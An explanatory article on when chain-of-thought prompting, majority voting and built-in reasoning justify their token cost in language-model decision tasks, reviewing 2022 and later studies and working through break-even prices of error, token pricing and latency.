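# When chain-of-thought and majority voting are worth their extra tokens in language-model decisions

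## Step-by-step prompting, majority voting and built-in reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting both make a large language model do more computation before it gives a final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gives the model instructions or examples that lead it to write out reasoning steps before its answer. In majority voting, the user asks the model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. Google researchers published both methods in 2022 and tested them mostly on school mathematics. Both multiply the amount of text the user pays for. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, so much of that extra text now appears even when the user doesn't request it.

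Whether the extra text is worth generating is a practical question in decision tasks, where the model must pick one option or action. For example, a moderation system flags a message or lets it through, a clinical assistant recommends one of several treatments, and a purchasing agent accepts or rejects a supplier's offer. The part of the output that counts may be a single word, so a direct answer, meaning one without written reasoning before it, can be very short. Even brief reasoning can make the output many times longer.

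### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers bill by the token. A common word such as "the" is one token, while a rare word is split into several. A model's vocabulary usually contains about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026). To write, the model converts the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed stack of layers, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, the software appends it to the input, and the calculation runs again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes.

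The selection rule may be greedy, which means that it always takes the most probable token, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is. If the last layer gives candidate token *i* the score *z_i*, the chance of drawing that token at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At *T* = 0.7 they are about 77%, 18% and 4%, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy. Each sampled token affects the ones after it, so two runs on the same question can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. The model's modal answer is the one it is most likely to give across many such runs.

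Because the stack has a fixed depth, a model that answers at once can do only a fixed amount of sequential calculation. Writing out steps loosens that limit, since each intermediate result becomes part of the input to the next pass. *CoLT* (Hu et al., 2026) cites a proof that written steps let transformers, the standard design for language models, solve inherently serial problems that are out of reach for models of constant depth. The proof concerns what such a network can compute in principle, so it does not guarantee that a particular model will write good steps. It also has little bearing on decisions that involve no serial chain, and spotting an abusive message may well be one of these.

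### One question, four ways

Suppose a purchasing agent has a budget of $3,600. A supplier offers 400 units at $9 each, with 5% off the goods for prompt payment, plus $150 for delivery. The goods come to $3,600, the discount takes off $180, and delivery brings the total to $3,570. That is $30 under budget, so the agent should accept. The token counts that follow are illustrative and cover output only.

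When asked for a direct answer, the model writes "Accept" or "Reject", perhaps 5 tokens with the formatting, so it has to do all the arithmetic in those few forward passes.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to reason step by step. The model writes out the price of the goods, the discount, the delivery charge and the comparison with the budget before giving its verdict. This takes about 100 tokens.

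Self-consistency, the method of Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, starts from the same chain-of-thought prompt. The user samples *N* chains at a temperature above zero, extracts the final answer from each, counts the answers and returns the most frequent:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here *a_i* is the answer at the end of chain *i*, and the indicator equals 1 when that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. Suppose that seven of ten chains end in "Accept", while three omit the discount, reach $3,750 and end in "Reject". The vote returns "Accept" and uses about 1,000 tokens. This is usually called a majority vote, but it is strictly a plurality vote, since the winner needs only the most votes. As *N* grows, the vote becomes more likely to return the model's most probable answer, even if that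 answer is wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which decision tasks naturally provide.

A model with built-in reasoning gets only the question, as in the direct case, but it has been trained to write out long reasoning by default. The user may see only the verdict. For this offer, 800 tokens is plausible, but OpenAI's developer documentation gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

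### The experiments of 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) placed eight sample questions with worked solutions before the test question in the prompt. The baseline prompt gave only the answers to its sample questions. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with the baseline prompt, but after seeing worked solutions it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

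The main test was GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 17.9% of them in the baseline and 56.9% with chains of thought, a gain of 39 percentage points. The gain depended on both the model and the problem. Chains of thought lowered accuracy for most models under 10 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. On one-step problems, PaLM-540B scored 94.1% with or without them.

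Two of their controls tested why the steps help. On GSM8K, another Google model, LaMDA-137B, scored 6.5% without chains of thought and 14.3% with them. It scored 6.4% when the examples led it to write a row of dots in place of reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. Extra tokens alone therefore did not improve accuracy. The gain came from meaningful steps that the model could read before answering.

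Step-by-step prompting had mixed results on questions closer to decisions. PaLM-540B went from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost six points on the same test. Wei and colleagues warned that a model is much more likely to reach the right answer by faulty reasoning in yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so a correct answer there is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct sum is.

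Step-by-step prompting can work without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it write, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the baseline answers often came in the wrong form. The gain disappeared when Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase used to get the final answer, with the baseline scoring 54.3% and step-by-step prompting 52.3%.

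Wang and colleagues then added majority voting, sampling 40 chains per question from each of four models, at a temperature of 0.7 for PaLM-540B, and averaging the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, one greedy chain from PaLM-540B scored 56.5% (slightly below Wei and colleagues' figure for the same set-up), and the vote scored 74.4%. One of their examples shows how voting can correct an error. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40, while sampled chains accounted for both stops and gave 25. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain did no better than plain counting, at 74.1%. Accuracy tended to be higher when more chains agreed with the winning answer, so a split vote can serve as a warning that the answer may be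 wrong.

Forty chains use forty times as many output tokens as one, and Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10, which gives most of the gain in most cases. Their paper's classification results are less well known than its mathematics results and closer to decision tasks. In two of the benchmarks, e-SNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| PaLM-540B, accuracy | Direct answer | One chain | Vote over chains |
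|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 17.9% | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| e-SNLI (classification) | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE (classification) | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |

The direct figure for GSM8K comes from Wei and colleagues and the rest from Wang and colleagues. On the classification tasks, a single chain scored lower than the direct answer. Majority voting beat the direct answer by 2.6 points on e-SNLI and 1.5 on RTE, which are small gains for so many tokens compared with the 56 points gained in mathematics.

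### From the prompt to the training

Built-in reasoning comes from further training, unlike the gains in those experiments, which came from prompting unchanged models. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes fine-tuning on written chains of thought as the most direct method and reinforcement learning from outcome-based rewards as the most prominent one today. In the latter, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores the final answers, and training makes the token choices behind the successful attempts more probable, so no one has to write reasoning for the model to copy. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are the standard examples of models with built-in reasoning. They do well on complex tasks but, as *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) notes, often write extremely long chains, which adds substantial computation and delay.

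Users control built-in reasoning mainly through an effort setting. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though each model supports only part of it. OpenAI lists classification, a decision task, among the common uses of "none", but its GPT-6.2 Astra does not support that setting. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* likewise lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on which users cannot turn reasoning off. At a given effort setting, the amount of reasoning still varies with the request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model assesses each request and may reason a lot, a little or not at all.

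This makes results from 2022 a poor guide to how much the same prompts would help today. A model told to reason step by step might now have done so anyway, and the baseline of answers without reasoning has become hard to reproduce. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models with downloadable weights to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time.

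### Three kinds of cost

The extra text adds to the price, the waiting time and the computing capacity used, and the balance between them differs by method. The next table converts the illustrative token counts into all three, assuming that each chain grows by 100 tokens a second. The price and server speed are real figures for one large open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, from *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026).

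| Method | Output tokens | Price of 1,000 decisions | Wait for one decision | Decisions per second on one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5 | $0.02 | under 0.1 s | 8,880 |
| One chain of thought | 100 | $0.36 | 1 s | 444 |
| Vote over ten chains | 1,000 | $3.60 | 1 s in parallel, 10 s in sequence | 44 |
| Built-in reasoning | 800 | $2.88 | 8 s | 55 |

The table leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt. For a five-token answer, reading the prompt would take more computation than writing the answer, so the first row understates how much a direct answer needs.

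Providers bill reasoning as output whether or not the user sees it. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens before a 300-token answer, billed as about 3,300 tokens. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning, though it shows users at most a summary. Hidden reasoning made up a median 94.7% of the cost across the reasoning runs that Wani and colleagues examined. Whether a more expensive method is worth a few dollars per thousand decisions depends on the price of error, which is what the user would pay to avoid one wrong decision. The method is worth using when that price is above some break-even level.

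Majority voting multiplies tokens far more than it multiplies delay, because separate chains do not depend on each other. Ten can run at once, and the user waits only for the slowest. A single long chain of built-in reasoning cannot be sped up this way, because its tokens must come one after another. Built-in reasoning also carries a risk when a user caps output to control spending. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can use up the whole allowance before any visible text appears, so the user pays without getting a decision. The company suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

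Running ten chains in parallel takes up ten times as much of a machine's capacity at once as running a single chain. Wani and colleagues measured 44,400 tokens a second for Qwen3.5-397B on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which they price at $1.013 million over five years. That is $0.142 per million tokens, against $3.60 from a cloud provider, and would cut the cost in the ten-vote row from $3.60 to about 14 cents. All three researchers work for Lenovo, which sells servers. Their calculation assumes that the server is busy around the clock, and they acknowledge that for intermittent work the cost per token is higher and the cloud may remain the better choice.

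## The case for spending more: errors usually cost more than tokens

Even a vote over ten short chains of thought costs less than half a cent per decision. A wrong decision often costs far more, because someone has to redo a job or a patient goes home with the wrong diagnosis. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument for buying the extra tokens.

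They advise anyone automating meaningful human work to use the most powerful model available in most cases, rather than economise on computation. Advanced reasoning models cost them between $0.01 and $0.10 per question, which is very little next to a human wage. They suspect that researchers who set a budget first and then look for the best accuracy within it picked up the habit from the IT industry. They expect cost budgets to matter less for AI that does human work, because it is likely to bring in revenue.

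### Putting a price on a mistake

Researchers often plot models by accuracy and cost and discard any model that another one beats on both. The models left over form what economists call a Pareto frontier. A buyer still has to choose between a cheap model that makes more mistakes and an expensive one that makes fewer, and the chart offers no way to do it. Zellinger and Thomson convert everything into dollars, so that each query has a single cost:

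$$\text{cost} = C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E \mathbb{1}_E$$

Here *C* is the token bill, *L* is the delay, and the indicator equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The price of latency, *λ_L*, is what the user (the organisation that deploys the model) would pay to get the answer one second sooner, and *λ_E* is the price of error. An optional term adds a cost for questions that the model declines to answer.

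The prices of errors and latency depend on the use. For a hospital that takes medical notes with a language model, Zellinger and Thomson price an error above $100 and latency at perhaps $1 a minute. For an online shop's search box, they suggest about $1 per error, but every extra tenth of a second drives customers away.

### The break-even price of error

Over many queries, the average of the indicator is the error rate *e*. Suppose method 2 uses more tokens than method 1 and makes fewer errors. Method 2 has the lower total cost when

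$$C_2 + \lambda_L L_2 + \lambda_E e_2 < C_1 + \lambda_L L_1 + \lambda_E e_1$$

Collecting the error terms on one side and dividing by the drop in the error rate gives

$$\lambda_E > \frac{(C_2 - C_1) + \lambda_L (L_2 - L_1)}{e_1 - e_2}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even price of error, the extra money spent for each error avoided. Method 2 is worth using if an error costs the user more than that. If method 2 makes at least as many errors as method 1, it isn't worth the extra money at any price of error.

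The next table gives an example with invented accuracies and token counts. Output costs $15 per million tokens, and the calculation leaves out delay and prompt tokens for now.

| Method | Output tokens | Token cost | Accuracy | Break-even price against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20 | $0.0003 | 90% | |
| One chain of thought | 400 | $0.0060 | 92% | $0.29 |
| Vote over ten chains | 4,000 | $0.0600 | 93% | $5.40 |

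One chain adds $0.0057 per decision and avoids two errors in every hundred decisions, which comes to $0.285 per avoided error. The vote adds another $0.054 per decision and avoids only one more error in a hundred, or $5.40 per additional avoided error.

Each method should be compared with the next cheaper one, not with the cheapest. If an error costs $3, the average total cost of a decision is 30.0 cents with direct answers, 24.6 cents with one chain and 27.0 cents with the vote, so the single chain is the best choice. A user who compared the vote only with the direct answer might choose the vote, because it costs $0.0597 more per decision and avoids three errors in a hundred, which gives a break-even price of $1.99 per error. But the single chain avoids two of those three errors for about half a cent more per decision than the direct answer.

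The user should rank the methods by cost and drop any that costs more than another without making fewer errors. If the step up to a method has a higher break-even price than the step after it, the user should drop that method too. The user should then move up the list one method at a time, stopping before the first step whose break-even price exceeds the price of an error. On the e-SNLI classification benchmark, a single chain scored lower than the direct answer, so the vote should be compared with the direct answer. If each of the vote's 40 chains ran to 100 tokens, at $15 per million, its 2.6-point gain would cost about $2.30 per avoided error.

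Delay can raise these figures a lot. At 100 tokens a second, the single chain takes 3.8 seconds longer than the direct answer. If the user values time at $1 a minute, that wait costs 6.3 cents, about eleven times as much as the extra tokens, and the break-even price rises from $0.29 to $3.45. Ten chains run in parallel take about as long as one, so the vote's break-even price stays near $5.40. Running them one after another adds 36 seconds and raises that price to $65.40.

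### What tokens cost in late 2026

The $15 in the example is Google Cloud's price for a million output tokens, including reasoning tokens, from Gemini 4 Neon. The table below compares it with other list prices from Google, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The GPT-6 Luna price comes from OpenAI's longer price list. The last two columns repeat the worked example at each price with the same token counts and accuracies, although real models would differ in both.

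| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Break-even: one chain over direct | Break-even: ten votes over one chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.76 | $14.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | $0.38 | $7.20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $0.29 | $5.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.19 | $3.60 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.14 | $2.70 |
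| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.18 |

The break-even price differs by a factor of 80 between the most and least expensive models. Prices also change within a year, in either direction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. The price of Gemini 4 Carbon rose from a promotional $10 to $20 on December 1.

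Anthropic charges half price for requests sent in batches, which halves the token part of any break-even price for users who can wait. Users in a hurry can pay double for fast mode, which writes up to 2.5 times as fast. If Claude Opus 5.5 normally wrote 100 tokens a second, fast mode would deliver 1,000 tokens six seconds sooner for two extra cents, or about 20 cents per minute saved. Anyone who values time at much more than that would do better to pay for fast mode than to give up the reasoning.

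A chain of thought and a direct answer each need one reading of the prompt, so its cost cancels out when comparing them. A user who votes with ten separate calls pays for the prompt ten times. With a 1,000-token prompt on Gemini 4 Neon, the nine extra readings add 2.7 cents and raise the vote's break-even price from $5.40 to $8.10. If Google's cache serves all nine at its discounted rate, the break-even price is about $5.54.

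### Hard mathematics with six models

Zellinger and Thomson tested their framework on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems graded by difficulty. Their main results cover 500 questions at the hardest level. Three models had built-in reasoning (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B) and three did not (GPT-4.1 and two Llama models from Meta). All six received an instruction to think step by step. The experiment therefore measures what built-in reasoning adds to chain-of-thought prompting, and does not test direct answers or majority voting.

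The reasoning models made far fewer errors. They also cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. Zellinger and Thomson then looked for the critical price of error, above which the reasoning models are the better buy, and they report several values:

- $0.20 comes from comparing the average reasoning model with the average non-reasoning model when delay costs nothing.
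- $10 comes from picking the best single model for each combination of prices, with latency at up to $5 a minute.
- $100 comes from the same comparison with latency at $10 a minute, although the paper's introduction gives $10 for that case.
- $0.01 appears in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion. It also assumes that delay costs nothing, but Zellinger and Thomson attach no calculation to it.

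The $0.20 figure is safer to quote for the case where latency is free, because the comparison behind it is clear. However, it averages over models with output prices from $0.88 to $8 per million tokens, so it doesn't describe any single model. The $0.01 figure may come from comparing the best models of each kind, but that is a guess. The $10 and $100 figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

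Most of the difference between $0.20 and $10 comes from delay. At $5 a minute, waiting half a minute costs $2.50, which is 25 to 250 times as much as the $0.01 to $0.10 spent on tokens for a question. When a well-paid person is waiting for the answer, the savings from fewer errors mainly have to cover that person's time.

To show how low $0.20 is, Zellinger and Thomson imagine a task that takes a person five minutes and has to be redone after a mistake. The mistake costs more than $0.20 once the worker earns about $2.40 an hour, and it costs about $0.60 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. By the same reckoning, the ten-vote step in the worked example, at $5.40, is worthwhile only if a mistake wastes about 11 minutes of work by someone paid $30 an hour. Lost wages therefore easily justify a single chain of thought, but they justify voting only when mistakes take longer to fix.

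The experiment also tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one when its confidence is low. When delay was assigned no cost, Qwen3-235B alone generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. However, a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B beat Qwen3-235B at error costs up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B did worse on its own than the smaller Llama but was better at judging whether its own answers were right. It also graded every answer in the experiment, which Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge may have slightly inflated its results.

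### Decisions outside mathematics

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reasoning can pay for itself on a decision task. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept, reject or keep working on simulated laboratory samples, in a setting where the best choice could be calculated exactly. Accepting a good sample earned one unit, and accepting a bad one lost one. Over 1,200 decisions, the model's choices fell short of the best ones by an average of 0.268 units when it answered directly and 0.057 when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised the cost per decision from $0.00031 to $0.00055. Dividing the extra cost by the gain shows that reasoning pays for itself if accepting a good sample is worth more than about a tenth of a cent.

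Much of that gain came from avoiding one kind of mistake, in which the model asked to continue when no time was left. A better prompt might have prevented it more cheaply. Higher effort raised the cost per decision to $0.00075 without a detectable improvement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already did nearly as well without reasoning and showed no detectable gain from it.

Marking schoolwork gives a less dramatic result. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) tested five models on yes/no judgments about 900 conversations with high-school mathematics students, using the majority verdict of three human raters as the reference. The cheapest configuration cost $0.27 per thousand calls and scored 0.750 for agreement with the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most accurate cost $3.88 and scored 0.794. If "yes" and "no"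 were about equally common, the difference is roughly two percentage points of accuracy, and each avoided error cost about 16 cents, which a teacher on $30 an hour earns in about 20 seconds. However, most of the extra money went on a better model, and voting with up to seven calls brought no significant gain. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) attributes this pattern to strong models already answering reliably in one pass.

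### A price for a wrong diagnosis

Medicine is the obvious place for a high price of error, and Zellinger and Thomson try to calculate one from malpractice suits. They multiply the cost of a suit by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one, and get that chance from Bayes' theorem:

$$\lambda_E = \text{cost of a suit} \times \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{suit}) \times P(\text{suit})}{P(\text{error})} = \$500{,}000 \times \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}}{\tfrac{1}{100}} \approx \$333$$

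The $500,000 is a published mean payout of $485,348, rounded up, and two thirds is the share of suits that follow an actual error. A doctor faces a claim about once every 13.5 years and makes, by their estimate, about 100,000 diagnoses in that time. They got the error rate of one in a hundred by adjusting a finding that one adult in twenty experiences a diagnostic error each year.

The calculation starts with an estimate of "about $1,000" and later gives a range of $100 to $1,000, but its inputs produce $333. The error rate is the least certain input. At one error in 20 diagnoses the result would be $67, and at one in 1,000 it would be $3,333. All of these figures are well above the $5.40 at which ten votes break even.

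More seriously, $333 is just the hospital's average legal exposure per error, since on these inputs one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit. It leaves out the harm to the other 1,499 patients, the cost of treating the wrong disease, and any damage to the hospital's reputation. Including the harm to patients would probably make the figure much higher, which strengthens the case for paying for the extra tokens.

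### Where the argument is weaker

Most users can only guess their price of error, but they only need to know whether it is above or below the break-even price. Someone who thinks an error costs between $50 and $5,000 can pay for the ten votes in the example without narrowing the range. For this reason, Zellinger and Thomson recommend checking a range of prices, and they find that the best model often stays the same over much of it.

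The accuracy gain can be harder to estimate than the cost of an error. Suppose a user tests one chain on 1,000 decisions and ten votes on another 1,000, and finds accuracies of 92% and 93%. The standard error of that one-point difference is about 1.2 points, so the true gain could be zero or about three points. With no gain, voting isn't worth its tokens however much an error costs. With a three-point gain, it breaks even at an error cost below $2. Running both methods on the same decisions would narrow the range, but measuring gains this small still takes a large test.

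Another way to avoid guessing is to fix an exchange rate between accuracy and tokens. Wani and colleagues divide the gain in percentage points by the factor by which output tokens grow, and treat a score of 1 as break-even. Gaining five points for five times the tokens scores exactly 1. In the worked example, one chain gains two points for 20 times the tokens and scores only 0.1, even though it is worth its price once an error costs 29 cents. The score is misleadingly low because the direct answer is so short. Wani and colleagues call their threshold a convention that users can adjust, and for short decisions it needs to be much lower.

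Their data support the step-by-step comparison. The most expensive setting can score lower than a cheaper one, and then it is a waste however much an error costs. Raising DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum effort lowered its score by 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and raising GPT-5.2 from medium to extra-high effort lowered its score on a coding benchmark by half a point.

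Volume alone doesn't weaken the case for spending more, although high-volume screening is the usual counterexample. In the worked example, a platform that checks ten million messages a day would pay $57,000 more a day for one chain per message and avoid 200,000 errors. That is still 28.5 cents per avoided error, because volume multiplies both the token cost and the number of errors avoided. Screening is a hard case because one misjudged message may cost the platform only a few cents and the direct answer may already be very accurate. If the chain raised accuracy from 99.5% to 99.7%, an error would have to cost $2.85 for the chain to break even. At Claude Haiku 5.5's price the same tokens would cost $1,900 a day, so a cheaper model may make the chain worth its cost. Zellinger and Thomson leave popular web applications and large database jobs out of their analysis.

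For such loads, the reasoning model doesn't have to process every question. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) reports that putting a faster model in front of DeepSeek-R1 to handle half the load cut cost by about 36% and delay by about 27%, with a 3% fall in a combined measure of accuracy and deferral.

Using a single price for errors also assumes that they all do equal harm, which is true of a mathematics benchmark only because its errors harm no one. Suppose direct answers produce 9 minor errors and 1 serious one per hundred decisions, while a chain of thought produces 6.5 minor and 1.5 serious. The chain of thought is two percentage points more accurate, but if a minor error costs $1 and a serious one $50, its errors cost about 82 cents per decision, compared with 59 cents for direct answers. When false alarms and misses differ in cost, each needs its own price and error rate.

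The formula also assumes that the loss from delay grows at a constant rate, but some decisions have a deadline instead. In a version of their experiment that offered only accept or reject, Barazandeh and colleagues replaced any late answer with an automatic rejection. Reasoning beat direct answers by 0.123 units per decision with a 60-second limit, but by only 0.005 with a 2.1-second limit. When they replayed recorded answers against the shorter limit, the late answers were worth about five times as much as the on-time ones, because the model tended to reason longest where reasoning helped most. Multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that arrived in time therefore predicted about twice the benefit that reasoning delivered. With a hard deadline, a user has to record the value and arrival time of each answer together, because the averages used in the break-even formula will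 overstate the benefit of the extra tokens.

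## The case for selective use: step-by-step prompting helps mainly with calculation and logic

Even when errors are serious, extra tokens are justified only if they make errors rarer. Supporters of selective use think that step-by-step prompting reduces errors on a fairly narrow set of tasks, mostly those that involve calculation or formal logic. On other tasks, in their view, the added text barely changes the answer and sometimes makes it worse. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected the main evidence for this view in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*.

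### What 1,218 comparisons found

Sprague and colleagues started with 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers on the same model and dataset. Those papers contain 1,218 comparisons. Where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best one for each method. They left out majority voting, outside tools, and models fine-tuned to write chains of thought.

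Sprague and colleagues found that chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. In all other categories, which include text classification and commonsense questions, accuracy averaged 56.8% with a chain and 56.1% without. They don't consider this 0.7-point difference a success for chains of thought, because a chain also uses more computation.

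They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The last column of the table below applies the earlier worked example to their results, with 380 extra output tokens at $15 per million.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points | Break-even price of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 | $0.02 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 | $0.05 |
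| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 | $0.14 |
| Soft reasoning (stories, legal aptitude questions) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 | $0.29 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 | $0.63 |

The last column shows a weakness in the argument for selective use. Even a gain of 0.9 points, if it is real, pays for itself once an error costs more than 63 cents. Small average gains therefore don't rule out a chain of thought. The argument depends on tasks where the gain is zero or negative, and there are many. On the commonsense questions, for example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 3.5 points. Sprague and colleagues also ran 182 significance tests on the bottom three rows of the table, with a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests. Only 59 showed a significant gain, and 26 of those came from two related benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU Pro.

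The argument is stronger against majority voting, because it uses far more tokens. Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*, measured how many extra tokens per question three small open-weight models needed for each additional percentage point of accuracy. Moving from the bare question to a chain of thought with worked examples took about 65 tokens per point, and moving from there to a vote over ten chains took about 6,700. At $15 per million tokens, each avoided error costs roughly 10 cents in the first case and $10 in the second. Both costs are upper limits, since the counts include prompt tokens, which are cheaper. They are also averages over a mix of three benchmarks, one of them entirely mathematics.

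### The equals sign

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, and MMLU Pro is a harder version. Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature of the questions on these tests that would show whether a chain of thought had helped. A classifier trained on all the words in the question and the model's reply did no better than checking for an equals sign.

For about 10% of MMLU questions, either the question or the reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o contained an equals sign. These questions accounted for 2.4 of the 4.2 points that the model gained from reasoning, so the gain was about 23 points on them and 2 points on the rest. On MMLU Pro, 44% of questions had the sign, and the gains were about 39 points on those questions and 1 point on the rest.

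The paper is best known for the finding that as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign, but that figure is near the top of the range across models. For the median model, the share was about 62% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU Pro.

A user can't apply this test before spending tokens on the chain, because it depends on the model's reply as well as the question. The user can instead look for numbers, dates and thresholds in the question. The subject is a less reliable guide. Business questions were among those that gained most on MMLU Pro, and Sprague and colleagues found that many of them contained calculations.

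### Planning and execution

To explain the pattern, Sprague and colleagues divide a symbolic problem into two stages. Planning turns the question into a formal specification, and execution works through that specification to an answer. In the purchasing example, planning means setting up the comparison between 400 × $9 × 0.95 + $150 and $3,600. Execution means calculating that the first amount is $3,570, which is smaller.

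They tested planning and execution separately. The model first wrote a plan as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. Then either the model answered at once, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a solver (a Python interpreter or a theorem prover) ran the plan. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and ContextHub and FOLIO are tests of logical deduction.

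| Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

On GSM8K, writing a plan and then answering immediately scored only 3 points higher than answering directly, while a chain of thought scored 57 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from carrying out the steps.

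The solver did much better than the chain on GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub because it carries out each operation exactly. A language model predicts each intermediate result, and a mistake in one carries over into the next. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 67% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes recent work that found accuracy rising and then falling as chains get longer, and attributed the fall to this buildup of errors. The paper itself attributes the fall to the limited capacity of the model's attention, the mechanism that draws on information from earlier tokens.

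A solver can't repair a bad plan, and it can only run a plan that is valid code. On FOLIO, a sixth of Llama's plans failed to run, and the solver scored slightly below chain of thought. Nearly half of the smaller Mistral 7B's plans failed to run. On ordinary GSM8K, the arithmetic is easy enough that the solver had no advantage.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The explanation may hold for longer. If it does, prompted reasoning should help most when the model already knows the procedure but can't carry it out in one pass. The gain should shrink as newer models do more of the calculation in one pass.

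One of the team's own datasets fits the first prediction well, since step-by-step reasoning became useful once the prompt supplied the plan. The model reads a story and assigns people to jobs. With only an instruction to reason step by step, ten of the 14 models did worse than with direct answers, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. With one worked example in the prompt, Llama scored 63.6% answering directly and 89.2% reasoning step by step. Sprague and colleagues think the example made the complicated last step clearer.

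### When reasoning lowers accuracy

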